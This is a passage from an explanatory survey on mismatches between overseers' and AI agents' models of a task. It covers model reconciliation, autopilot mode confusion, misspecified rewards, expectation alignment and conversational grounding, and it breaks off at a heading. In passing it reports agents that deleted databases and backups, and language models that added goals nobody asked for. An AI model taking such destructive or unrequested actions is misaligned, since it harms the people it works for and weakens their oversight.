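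Vasileiou and colleagues measure understanding by how similar the person's knowledge base becomes to the agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their worked example, similarity reaches 0.90 after the dialogue, compared with 0.50 after a single explanation. A high score is useful if the overseer wants to predict the agent, but it is a bad sign if the overseer has adopted the agent's false beliefs. The measure can't distinguish the two cases.

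To apply formal argumentation to ordinary conversation, a person or a language model must also translate what people say into premises and claims. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the formal guarantees depend on how accurate and complete that translation is.

The framework in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) allows corrections in both directions. The dialogue can start when the person interrupts. It can also start when the robot sees the person do something that contradicts its expectations, so the person doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong.

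### Guessing the person's model with a language model

The wheelchair-mounted robot arm built by Besch and colleagues infers what a user believes from a single question. A user who asks why the robot can't pour from the thermos into the mug presumably thinks it knows both objects, can see them, and is able to pour. The robot's explanation is the first of these beliefs that conflicts with its records.

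The user can then overrule the robot. If the robot explains that it can't open a microwave because the microwave is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's record. The system then assumes that the user is right instead of assuming that the robot is. But if they disagree about an object the robot hasn't detected, the system first looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, so new evidence can settle the disagreement.

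Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 episodes, running each three times with a simulated copy of the robot. The system was always right when the problem was an object missing from the robot's records of the scene. Its explanations were wrong about 21% of the time when an unmet condition blocked an action, and its suggestions for recovering from a failed detection were wrong about 22% of the time. Many of the wrong explanations came from names in the robot's records. The robot listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms reduced the error rate for unmet conditions to about 8%.

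Such a system still depends on users asking questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which people without planning expertise often struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range of them. The researchers therefore had a language model suggest some.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can identify goals that a person has left unstated. They created 500 problems from five standard planning domains. In each, they removed one to five goals from the robot's version, so the robot didn't know everything the simulated human wanted. They also added two to four facts to the starting state in the human's version, so the human had false beliefs about the situation. A language model received both versions, without the hidden goals, along with the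 plan the human expected. It had to name all of the human's goals and no others.

In a second experiment, the language model first wrote questions about the human's goals. Another language model, DeepSeek, played the human and answered them while able to see the full list of goals. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B before and after the questions, with the final request worded the same way both times.

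| Domain | Gemma: fully correct | Gemma: added a wrong goal | Qwen: fully correct | Qwen: added a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13% → 42% | 19% → 38% | 19% → 27% | 25% → 38% |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 20% → 18% | 19% → 39% | 24% → 13% | 12% → 51% |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31% → 32% | 7% → 23% | 39% → 31% | 7% → 41% |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 22% → 21% | 22% → 44% | 52% → 37% | 5% → 34% |
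| Satellite (taking images) | 4% → 8% | 17% → 21% | 12% → 11% | 5% → 19% |

Asking questions helped Gemma greatly in Blocksworld but made Qwen perform worse in four of the five domains. In every domain, it made both models more likely to add goals that the human didn't have, a mistake that may lead an agent to do things nobody asked for. Even in the best result in the table, the model was wrong nearly half the time, although it had far more information about the human's beliefs than a real agent would have.

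Some of the errors came from DeepSeek's answers, which were sometimes false, such as when it claimed that the robot's list of goals was complete. At other times it listed the goals, which left the other model little to infer. The experiment therefore can't show how well these models would do with a real person, and both are much smaller than the strongest models available in late 2026. None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told it to, but a prompt that requests an immediate answer gives a model little reason to ask.

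### Comparing an autopilot with a pilot's picture of it

Aviation researchers have compared machines with their operators' models of them more exhaustively. They call it an "automation surprise" when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, showed how a computer could search for such surprises before anyone flies. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and checks whether a given property always holds. Rushby described both the autopilot and a pilot's simplified picture of it as state machines, which are sets of possible states with rules for moving between them. The model checker Murφ then ran the two together and looked for states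 where they disagreed.

The example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions in DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude on the control panel, which armed "altitude capture", the function that makes the aircraft level off at the chosen height. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered ALT CAP, a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. Entering this mode disarmed altitude capture.

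A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of ALT CAP, and because capture was no longer armed, nothing would stop the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. The captain intervened, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and then disarmed itself.

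Rushby's pilot model has one variable: whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. Once the pilot arms capture, this stays true until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns capture off. The autopilot model has two variables, the current mode and whether capture is armed. The models agree as long as

$$\text{pilot expects to level off} \iff (\text{capture is armed}) \ \text{or}\ (\text{mode}=\text{ALT CAP}).$$

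Murφ tried the possible events in different orders and found a sequence that breaks this condition.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

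The search took 0.24 seconds. Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a specification by hand, and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude and holds it. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found a new disagreement. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold the current altitude during the climb, capture would disarm, but the pilot would still expect capture to work later.

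Rushby changed the design so that holding an altitude only suspended capture, and Murφ then found a third disagreement. A pilot who pressed the capture button during ALT CAP would expect to cancel the leveling-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the button do nothing in that mode. Murφ then searched all seven states the combined models could reach and found no disagreement.

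Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed three criteria for judging whether an operator's model of a machine is adequate for a task. The model must never indicate a state that differs from the machine's actual state in a way that matters for the task. It must also include every relevant change the machine can make, and none that the machine can't. The captain's model left out that adjusting the climb rate during ALT CAP cancels the altitude limit, and after the adjustment it also indicated the wrong state. In the disagreement over the capture button, the pilot's model included a cancellation that the machine couldn't perform.

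An adequate model can leave out a lot. For example, after Rushby's repairs, a pilot who has never heard of ALT CAP can correctly predict whether the aircraft will level off.

Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about capture, and the program found many disagreements. Rushby then added a light that shows whether capture is armed and had the simulated pilot read it before every action. With this change, the pilot's model was correct after each of the pilot's own actions, however often the pilot forgot.

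All three repairs changed the autopilot, although the pilot's model was the wrong one. When many operators are likely to share a false belief, designers can sometimes change the system to match the belief more easily than they can correct every operator. Railway did something similar when it extended its undo period to the programming interface.

Rushby didn't know whether the specification matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he based the pilot model on plausible expectations rather than measurements of any pilot's beliefs. The search can therefore show that a design is likely to confuse people, but finding no disagreement doesn't prove that real pilots will understand the design. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the method with simulations of how pilots and automation interact over time.

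### When the machine is wrong about the world

Comparing two models shows where they differ, but not which one matches the world. The first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, involved both a difference between models and a mismatch with the world. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues examined the crash by comparing the machine's behavior with the pilots' likely model.

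The aircraft had several automatic systems that could tilt its nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Pulling back on the control column would stop this movement if the autopilot had caused it by mistake, but not if a system called MCAS had caused it. The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, so the same action would seem to work sometimes and not other times. Barshi and colleagues argue that a formal comparison during design could have exposed this inconsistency, although they did their own analysis after the accidents.

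MCAS also had false information about the flight. A faulty sensor on the left side gave a wrong reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. Alerts showed the crew that the left and right computers gave different values for the aircraft's speed and altitude, but the crew had to work out which side was correct. Finding the faulty sensor required independent evidence of what the aircraft was doing, because comparing the pilots' model with the design would not have revealed it.

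### What carries over to language-model agents

Rushby could compare the models exhaustively because both were written down and the autopilot's mode logic was small and finite. A single formula related the pilot model's one variable to the autopilot's two. Rushby could also leave out the aircraft's speed, exact altitude and other details that had no effect on the mode changes.

Most of this is missing for an agent built on a large language model. Its next action can depend on any text in its session and on billions of trained weights, so nobody can list its states or write complete rules for moving between them. The overseer's model is also hard to obtain. Pilots fly the same type of aircraft for years and learn it from common training material, which gives researchers a reasonable basis for a pilot model, but an overseer may give an agent a different task every hour, with assumptions that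 apply only to that task. Even with both models, someone would still have to decide which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other.

Engineers can check the tools an agent uses, which are often much simpler than the agent. For Railway's original service, they could have written down a customer's model in which any deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours. A search comparing that model with the service would have found a disagreement after one step, because deletion through the programming interface was immediate. This would have given Railway a reason to change the interface or warn customers before the PocketOS accident. The search would not have revealed that an agent working on a login problem was about to delete a volume.

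## Instructions that are right in the human's model and wrong in the agent's

People choose instructions that would produce the right result in the world as they understand it. If the agent's actions have different effects than they think, following the instruction exactly can produce a completely different result. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) formalize this failure in *Expectation Alignment* and give a method for an agent to infer from an instruction what the person expected. In their account, the instruction is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent acts to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

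### What makes a reward misspecified

The task has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. The agent's version of these is $\mathcal{D}^R$. The person's beliefs about what the agent can do and where its actions will lead are $\mathcal{D}^H$, which is the model $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ from model reconciliation with the goal removed. A policy $\pi$ specifies what the agent does in each state. Its occupancy $x^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent would be in state $s$, again with later visits counting for less, and is zero if the agent never reaches $s$.

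The person's expectation set $\mathbb{E}^H$ lists what they expect the instruction to bring about or prevent. Each expectation $e$ limits the occupancy of certain states, meaning how often the agent visits them. In the online shop, the overseer expects zero occupancy for any state in which customers' orders are gone, and more than zero for a state in which the test database is clear. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that people think in such numbers. The set can also include things a person would never mention because they think nothing else is possible, such as the backups surviving a deletion.

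A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the person thinks the agent might choose would meet all their expectations, judged in the person's own model. Such a reward is misspecified if the agent has at least one optimal policy that breaks an expectation in the agent's model. Let $\mathcal{P}^H(\mathcal{D}^H,\mathcal{R})$ be the policies the person anticipates under reward $\mathcal{R}$, let $\Pi^*(\mathcal{D}^R,\mathcal{R})$ be the agent's optimal policies, and let $e\models_{\mathcal{D}}\pi$ mean that $\pi$ meets expectation $e$ in model $\mathcal{D}$. Then

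$$\text{human-sufficient:}\quad e\models_{\mathcal{D}^H}\pi\ \text{ for all } \pi\in\mathcal{P}^H(\mathcal{D}^H,\mathcal{R}) \text{ and all } e\in\mathbb{E}^H,$$

$$\text{misspecified:}\quad e\not\models_{\mathcal{D}^R}\pi\ \text{ for some } \pi\in\Pi^*(\mathcal{D}^R,\mathcal{R}) \text{ and some } e\in\mathbb{E}^H.$$

A person can therefore choose a reward carefully and still get it wrong, because they may have false beliefs about the task or wrongly predict how the agent will plan.

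### The two switches

Suppose an agent can press one of two switches. Switch 1 leads to an unsafe state and switch 2 to a safe one, and the agent can do nothing more after reaching either state. The person wants the agent to reach the safe state but thinks switch 1 leads there and switch 2 leads to the unsafe state.

The agent acts only once, so a reward function for this task is two numbers, $r_1$ for pressing switch 1 and $r_2$ for pressing switch 2. The person will accept a reward function only if it makes switch 1 the best choice, which normally means $r_1>r_2$. The agent then presses switch 1 and ends up in the unsafe state. If $r_2>r_1$, the agent would reach the safe state, but the person would reject that reward function because they think it leads to the unsafe state.

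The remaining case is a tie, $r_1=r_2$. The person might accept this reward on the assumption that the agent will choose switch 1. Switch 1 is then also one of the agent's optimal choices, so the reward still counts as misspecified. Every reward the person would accept is therefore misspecified, even though the agent can reach the safe state.

This proves Mechergui and Sreedharan's main theorem, that for some pairs of models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They conclude that looking for the person's one "true" reward makes no sense. The expectation itself, that the agent should end up in the safe state, means the same thing in both models.

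### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

Mechergui and Sreedharan say the theorem rules out methods such as inverse reward design. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed this method for handling badly written rewards. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, writes a reward for a robot that she expects to drive over grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava. A robot using inverse reward design treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted, given the surroundings she had in mind. A reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior on grass and dirt, so the robot can't tell whether she wants it to avoid lava, and a cautious planner stays away.

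Defenders of inverse reward design can fairly reply that its rewards depend on features of the agent's whole path, such as the terrain it crosses, and that a feature can record where the agent ends up. A reward for reaching the safe state would satisfy the person and also send the agent to the right switch. The two-switch proof excludes this reward because the proof attaches rewards to actions and allows no action in the end states. If the agent could wait in the safe state, the person could reward waiting there, and one reward would work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework seems to need such a waiting action, since it measures visits to a state by counting the actions taken there. In their experiments, they attach rewards to states.

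The reply also suggests that overseers should describe the outcome they want. If the shop's overseer has the two servers reversed and says "delete the database on server A", an obedient agent deletes the live orders. Saying "delete the test database" prevents the overseer's mistake from causing harm, but it doesn't help if the agent has the servers reversed.

Inverse reward design can still help if the person has already rewarded switch 1. In the person's model, pressing switch 1 and reaching the safe state always happen together, so the reward is consistent with wanting either. An agent that knows about the person's mistake can see that in reality one can happen without the other, and can ask which one matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to the designer to be key. But their method takes the designer's world model as given, so it needs the same information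 about the person's beliefs as Mechergui and Sreedharan's method.

If an agent doesn't know what a person believes about the world, the reward it learns from them can reflect their false beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives the example of a person who thinks a grid wraps around, so that moving left from the leftmost cell leads to the other side. One way of learning from this person's choices assigns a high reward to moving left there, although the move leaves the agent where it is. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) proposes first learning how the person thinks actions work, then using those beliefs to interpret what they do. In simulations, this method recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while the standard method, which assumes the person's beliefs are correct, did not.

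The theorem is therefore a strong argument against passing a person's reward to the agent unchanged, but a weaker one against inferring a reward for outcomes.

### Asking about the states that block a policy

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers expectations instead of a reward. The two kinds it handles are forbidden states, which the agent must never visit, and goals, which it must visit.

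Treating states with low rewards as forbidden and states with high rewards as goals is not enough, because people often reward useful steps along the way and leave out anything they think is certain or impossible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) found that even slightly confusing steps with goals can cause severe misalignment, for example when an agent can keep returning to a useful step that earns little reward itself.

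The algorithm therefore looks at which policies the reward makes optimal in the person's model. If the person has checked all of these policies, none of them can visit a forbidden state, and all of them must visit every goal. The algorithm can then list the states that no optimal policy visits, which might be forbidden, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which might be goals. Both lists are usually too long, but they don't miss any forbidden state or goal.

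The agent then looks for a policy in its own model that avoids every state on the first list, $\widehat{F}$, and visits every state on the second, $\widehat{G}$. It does this with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve efficiently. Each candidate $s_i$ has a variable $d_i\geq 0$ that measures how far the policy falls short on that state, and the program makes the total shortfall as small as possible:

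$$\min_{x,\,d}\ \sum_{i\in\widehat{F}\cup\widehat{G}} d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x(s_i)=d_i \ \text{ for } i\in\widehat{F},\qquad x(s_j)+d_j\geq\varepsilon \ \text{ for } j\in\widehat{G},$$

where $x$ must be an occupancy that the agent can actually produce in its own model. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ is a correction. The paper prints the goal condition with "at least 0", which is always true because neither $x$ nor $d$ can be negative. An agent that stood still forever would satisfy it. The paper's condition for goals the person has confirmed has the same error and needs the same correction. The value of $\varepsilon$ also has to be small enough for a distant goal, since late visits add little to occupancy.

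If the total shortfall is zero, the agent has a policy that respects every candidate and can act without asking. Otherwise, the states with a positive $d$ are preventing such a policy, and the agent asks about them: "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit this one?" If the person says yes, the requirement becomes fixed. If they say no, the agent drops it and runs the program again. It stops when it finds a policy, runs out of candidates, or discovers that the confirmed requirements can't be met together.

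In the two-switch example, if arriving in a state counts as visiting it, the unsafe state is on the first list and the safe state is on the second. Pressing switch 2 is consistent with both lists, so the agent goes to the safe state without asking. The person rewarded switch 1, and the agent has correctly worked out what the reward was for.

### Results on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with four sizes of each and five random versions of each size. The simulated person was slightly wrong about every grid. The program answered the agent's questions from the correct list of goals and forbidden states. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest grids.

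| Domain | What the person gets wrong | Grid sizes | Questions asked | Expectations the baseline violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 4×4 → 11×11 | 2.2 → 14.3 | 1.6 → 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Has false information about the obstacles | 4×4 → 11×11 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 1.4 → 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Thinks the agent can't use certain doors | 5×5 → 12×12 | 1.4 → 4.4 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
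| Puddle | Has the terrain in the wrong places | 5×5 → 11×11 | 3.0 → 2.4 | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| Maze | Has false information about the paths | 3×3 → 9×9 | 1.7 → 7.5 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

The number of questions was small compared with the number of states (121 in an 11×11 grid). The slowest set of problems took under four minutes on average. An older method of choosing questions solved none of the problems within half an hour.

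The comparison uses a weak baseline, a modified form of inverse reward design that skips the inference that defines the original method. It puts a positive reward on every candidate goal and a negative reward on every candidate forbidden state, then plans, and it can't ask questions. The results show that an agent that asks about conflicts does better than one that trades them off without asking, but they provide little evidence of how the original method would have done. The new algorithm violated no expectations, which follows from its design because the simulated person always answered correctly.

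### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee that the agent will meet the overseer's expectations, or recognize that it can't, holds only if the agent knows the overseer's model, which is hard to obtain. A mistake about that model can stop the agent from asking the question that matters. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly assumes the overseer knows that deleting a database also deletes its backups. In the model the agent attributes to the overseer, the optimal policy leads to a state without backups, so the overseer appears to have accepted this. The algorithm takes the state off the forbidden list, and the agent deletes the backups without asking.

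Some mistakes about a person's beliefs matter less than others. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studied simulated people who underestimate how often a move goes astray. When an error in the assumed beliefs hardly changed the predicted behavior, the inferred reward stayed close to the true one. This is only indirect evidence about instructions, because the study inferred rewards from behavior, but it suggests that an agent mainly needs to be right about the beliefs that affect what the person would do.

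The algorithm also assumes that the person reasons perfectly about their own model. If they overlook an optimal policy that passes through a state they want to avoid, the algorithm leaves that state off its list of candidate forbidden states. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an extension for people who only tend to prefer better policies. In this version, a state is a candidate goal if at least one sufficiently likely policy visits it, and a candidate forbidden state if at least one such policy avoids it. Those lists could be far longer, and the paper reports no tests of how many questions this version would need.

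The answers must also be true, so the person has to understand the state the agent is describing and know whether they care about it. The algorithm also covers only expectations of the form "never" and "at some point", although the general definition can express a limit such as "the shop is offline at most 1% of the time". Its condition for a goal is weak, because a policy with a small chance of reaching the state can satisfy it.

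Finally, the agent's model must be correct. Suppose the person is right about the switches and the agent has them reversed. The agent knows what the person believes, thinks they are mistaken, and presses switch 2 to give them what they wanted. This takes it to the unsafe state, though following the reward would have been safe. The agent never asks, because the linear program finds no shortfall. Under this algorithm, the agent asks only when it can't satisfy all the candidate expectations at once, and many divergences never produce such a conflict. An agent that is about to depart from an instruction because it thinks the overseer is wrong should probably say so first, even if it sees no obstacle.

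### Working from a goal and a plan

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) presents an earlier version of the idea for ordinary planning, where the person gives a goal instead of a reward. In its example, a user asks a household robot to make tea. The user wants good tea but doesn't say so, and the nearest leaves, at the bottom of a cupboard, are poor. The user also suggests a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder, fetches the good leaves and makes the tea. The robot can't follow the plan because it can't climb ladders, but it can work out what the plan was meant to achieve.

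To do this, it simulates the plan in the user's model and lists the facts that would be true at the end. If $G^H$ is the stated goal, $G^*$ the full goal and $\pi^H$ the user's plan, then

$$G^H\subseteq G^*\subseteq \delta_{\mathcal{M}^H}(\mathcal{I}^H,\pi^H),$$

where the last term is the final state the user expects. (Here $\mathcal{M}^H$ is the user's model of the robot.) If the robot can make all those facts true in its own way, it must have satisfied the full goal. In the tea example it can't, because the final state includes the fact that it used the ladder. It has to ask whether the ladder matters. Over ten runs, it asked an average of 4.2 questions before settling on a plan.

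The robot asks about particular facts because a general question would probably fail. If it asked "Are you sure you only need tea?", a user wouldn't think to add that the tea should be made with water. But they could easily answer "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?"

This version handles the lost backups, which the cost test in model reconciliation misses. The shop's overseer expects the backups to still exist at the end, so an agent that knows this can copy them before deleting the database, even though the overseer never mentioned them. The agent doesn't need to ask, but the overseer doesn't learn that their belief about backups is false.

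The algorithm needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems, but in some of the others it saved few questions. In three of the five Logistics problems, it asked roughly 10 or 11 of the 12 possible questions. One Rover problem took an average of 29 questions, which few overseers would tolerate.

### When the agent isn't sure what the person believes

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement that the agent know the person's model. The agent instead starts with a set of models the person might have. The paper focuses on cases where the person leaves something out of an instruction because they think it will happen anyway.

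For example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum. They expect to cross the river and pass through the city center, and may be looking forward to both. The metro route gets them to the museum but skips the sights. Tulli and colleagues use the term "bottleneck" for a state that every route to the goal must pass through. A person may want to visit a bottleneck in their model but have no reason to ask for it, because they expect every route to include it. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all the models in its set, checks which ones it can visit together, and asks about the rest in an order that minimizes the expected number of questions.

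In 4×4 grids, the method took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In three of the four kinds of 8×8 grid, it took about 3 questions instead of nearly 12, though the computation took more than five minutes. Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials of each setup and did not test the method on people.

The set of possible models has to include the person's actual model, or the agent may miss what they wanted. Tulli and colleagues point out that an agent could in principle include every possible model. But any state is a bottleneck in some model, so the agent would have to treat every state as something the person might want. The agent needs to know something about what the person believes in order to ask only a few questions.

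## Common ground: what the parties take to be shared

People also have to estimate each other's beliefs whenever they talk, and they do it by tracking their common ground. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined common ground as information "presumed to be shared by the parties to a discourse" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*). Stalnaker (2002) traced the term to lectures by Paul Grice.

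The definition includes the word "presumed" because each party can only estimate what is shared. An overseer who asks the agent to clear "the old test database" presumes that the agent can tell which database is the old one. If it can't, the instruction can fail even though the overseer worded it sensibly.

### Why shared belief is not enough

Two people can believe the same thing without it being common ground. In the encyclopedia's example, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had sent one message to both of them, her visit would have been common ground.

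The difference can matter in the online shop. Suppose the team has swapped the two servers, so that server A now runs the live shop and server B holds the test copy. The overseer and the agent both know this, but the overseer thinks the agent still has the old settings file, which has the labels reversed. The overseer therefore tells the agent to clear "the one marked live", expecting it to go to server B. But the agent has updated its file, so it goes to server A and deletes the customers' orders. Both parties were right about the servers, and the overseer was wrong only about what the agent believed.

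The agent could have sent a note about the update. But until the overseer replies, the agent can't tell whether the next instruction uses the old labels or the new ones. When the overseer does reply, the overseer can't tell whether the agent has read the reply. If $Ep$ means that both parties believe $p$, then mutual belief in the strict sense requires

$$Ep \wedge EEp \wedge EEEp \wedge \cdots$$

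and each note adds only one more level. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had already described this regress early in the twentieth century, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*.

In practice, people stop the regress by relying on what they witness together. If two people are looking at the same broken cup, each can see the cup and see that the other sees it, so they assume all the higher levels at once. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) traces this idea to Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, who in 1981 listed several such shortcuts, including having heard the same remark and belonging to the same community.

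Both parties can read an agent's session log, but a line in it is a poor basis for common ground unless the agent has some sign that the overseer has read it. The agent that deleted Grigorev's database had unpacked the old archive during their session, and Grigorev didn't notice.

Common ground can also contain things that nobody believes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Stalnaker later widened the idea to cover shared attitudes other than belief. An overseer might say "assume last night's backup worked" to keep a planning discussion moving. If the agent later treats the backup's success as a fact, it has misread what they agreed.

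### How something said becomes common ground

Clark and Edward Schaefer (1989) and Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) described how people add to their common ground as they talk, a process they called grounding. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. Until then, the first person can't safely treat it as shared.

Suppose the overseer asks the shop's agent to clear the old test database. The request is a presentation. The agent finds two databases that fit the description, so it asks whether the overseer means the one the team stopped using on Monday. This question delays acceptance and starts a short side exchange, which ends when the overseer says yes.

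The agent then says it will empty all 43 tables but keep their structure. This gives the overseer a specific plan to check, and the overseer replies that the price table must stay as it is. That reply is a repair, a correction of a misunderstanding. The agent says it will empty the other 42, and the overseer tells it to go ahead.

The agent and its overseer have now established a shared understanding of which database to clear, what clearing means, and the one exception. They haven't mentioned which server the database is on, so if they have different servers in mind, the exchange would not reveal it.

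Clark and Schaefer ranked the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column of the table shows whether each kind of evidence would look different if the agent had the wrong database in mind, which is the test from Bayes' rule.

| Evidence | Example from the agent | If the agent had the wrong database in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | It keeps working and raises no objection | The same |
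| Relevant next turn | It asks when it should start | The same |
| Acknowledgment | "Understood" | The same |
| Demonstration | It names the database and the tables it will empty | Different names |
| Display | It repeats "clear the old test database" word for word | The same |

Repeating the speaker's words ranks highest because it proves that the listener heard them, which is often in doubt in speech. But words nearly always reach a language model intact, and the model can copy them without understanding them. A demonstration of what the model took the words to mean is therefore more useful to an overseer than a display of the words themselves.

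An acceptance is also something said, so in principle it needs accepting too. Clark and Schaefer answered that each step needs weaker evidence than the one before. A detailed request may call for a demonstration, the demonstration for a "yes", and the "yes" only for carrying on.

### More evidence when mistakes cost more

People try to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes, a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. They also try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker may offer a rough description and fix it if necessary, since composing a perfect one could take longer.

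Poelitz and colleagues describe a study by Andrew Monk in which pairs worked out the layout of a bank. Having a shared space for writing up their report helped people remember the arguments for a solution, but made no significant difference to how well they remembered the solution. Monk explained that pairs made sure they agreed on the solution with or without the shared space, because it mattered most, but were content with the arguments if nobody objected.

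A simple calculation shows why the standard should rise with the cost of a mistake. Let $G$ be the gain if the agent acts on a correct understanding, $L$ the loss if it acts on a wrong one, and $\lambda$ the likelihood ratio of the evidence, $P(e\mid\text{differ})/P(e\mid\text{match})$. Acting is worthwhile on average when

$$\lambda\times\frac{P(\text{differ})}{P(\text{match})}<\frac{G}{L}.$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has the wrong database in mind, which gives odds of 1 to 19. If a mistake would do ten times as much harm as success would do good, $\lambda$ can be as high as 1.9, so the agent can go ahead with no evidence at all. If a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm, $\lambda$ must be below 0.019. The overseer then needs evidence that an agent with the wrong database would give only about a fiftieth as often as one with the right database, and a reply of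 "Understood" is much weaker evidence than that.

### Grounding in conversations with language models

Early chat models rarely produced the kinds of remarks people use for grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They counted clarifying questions, acknowledgments and follow-up questions. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human expert's to contain one. In the emotional support conversations, the human experts asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and the model in 11%.

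Preference training seems to have contributed. Mistral 7B, an open model, didn't change in how well it agreed with people about where to use these acts when the researchers trained it on examples of following instructions, but agreement fell steadily when they trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. In the preference data, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained questions, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones.

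Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up rate to 42%, well above the human rate, but the model still asked at different points than people do. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of grounding.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

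The study's headline result, that language models clarify a third as often as humans, should be interpreted with care because it compares chatbots with the people using them. The chatbots clarified in 2% of their messages and the users in 6%. The humans who played assistants also clarified in only 2% of theirs, but they were handling simpler requests, so 2% may have been enough. The chatbots differed from the human assistants in how often they gave more than the user had asked for, at 45% of messages against 5%.

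Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start, but 30% if the previous message had also dealt with one. This doesn't prove that one failure causes the next, because a user with a difficult request is likely to have trouble throughout.

The researchers used these logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. Each request has one correct type of response, which is to ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up question, or simply answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was, so they were answering almost everything immediately. Adding a prompt only when a separate program predicted trouble raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small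 model, to 54%.

RIFTS is better evidence of this habit than of how much harm the habit does. Its correct responses are based on how users reacted to older OpenAI models. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many people would prefer an answer. All the models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

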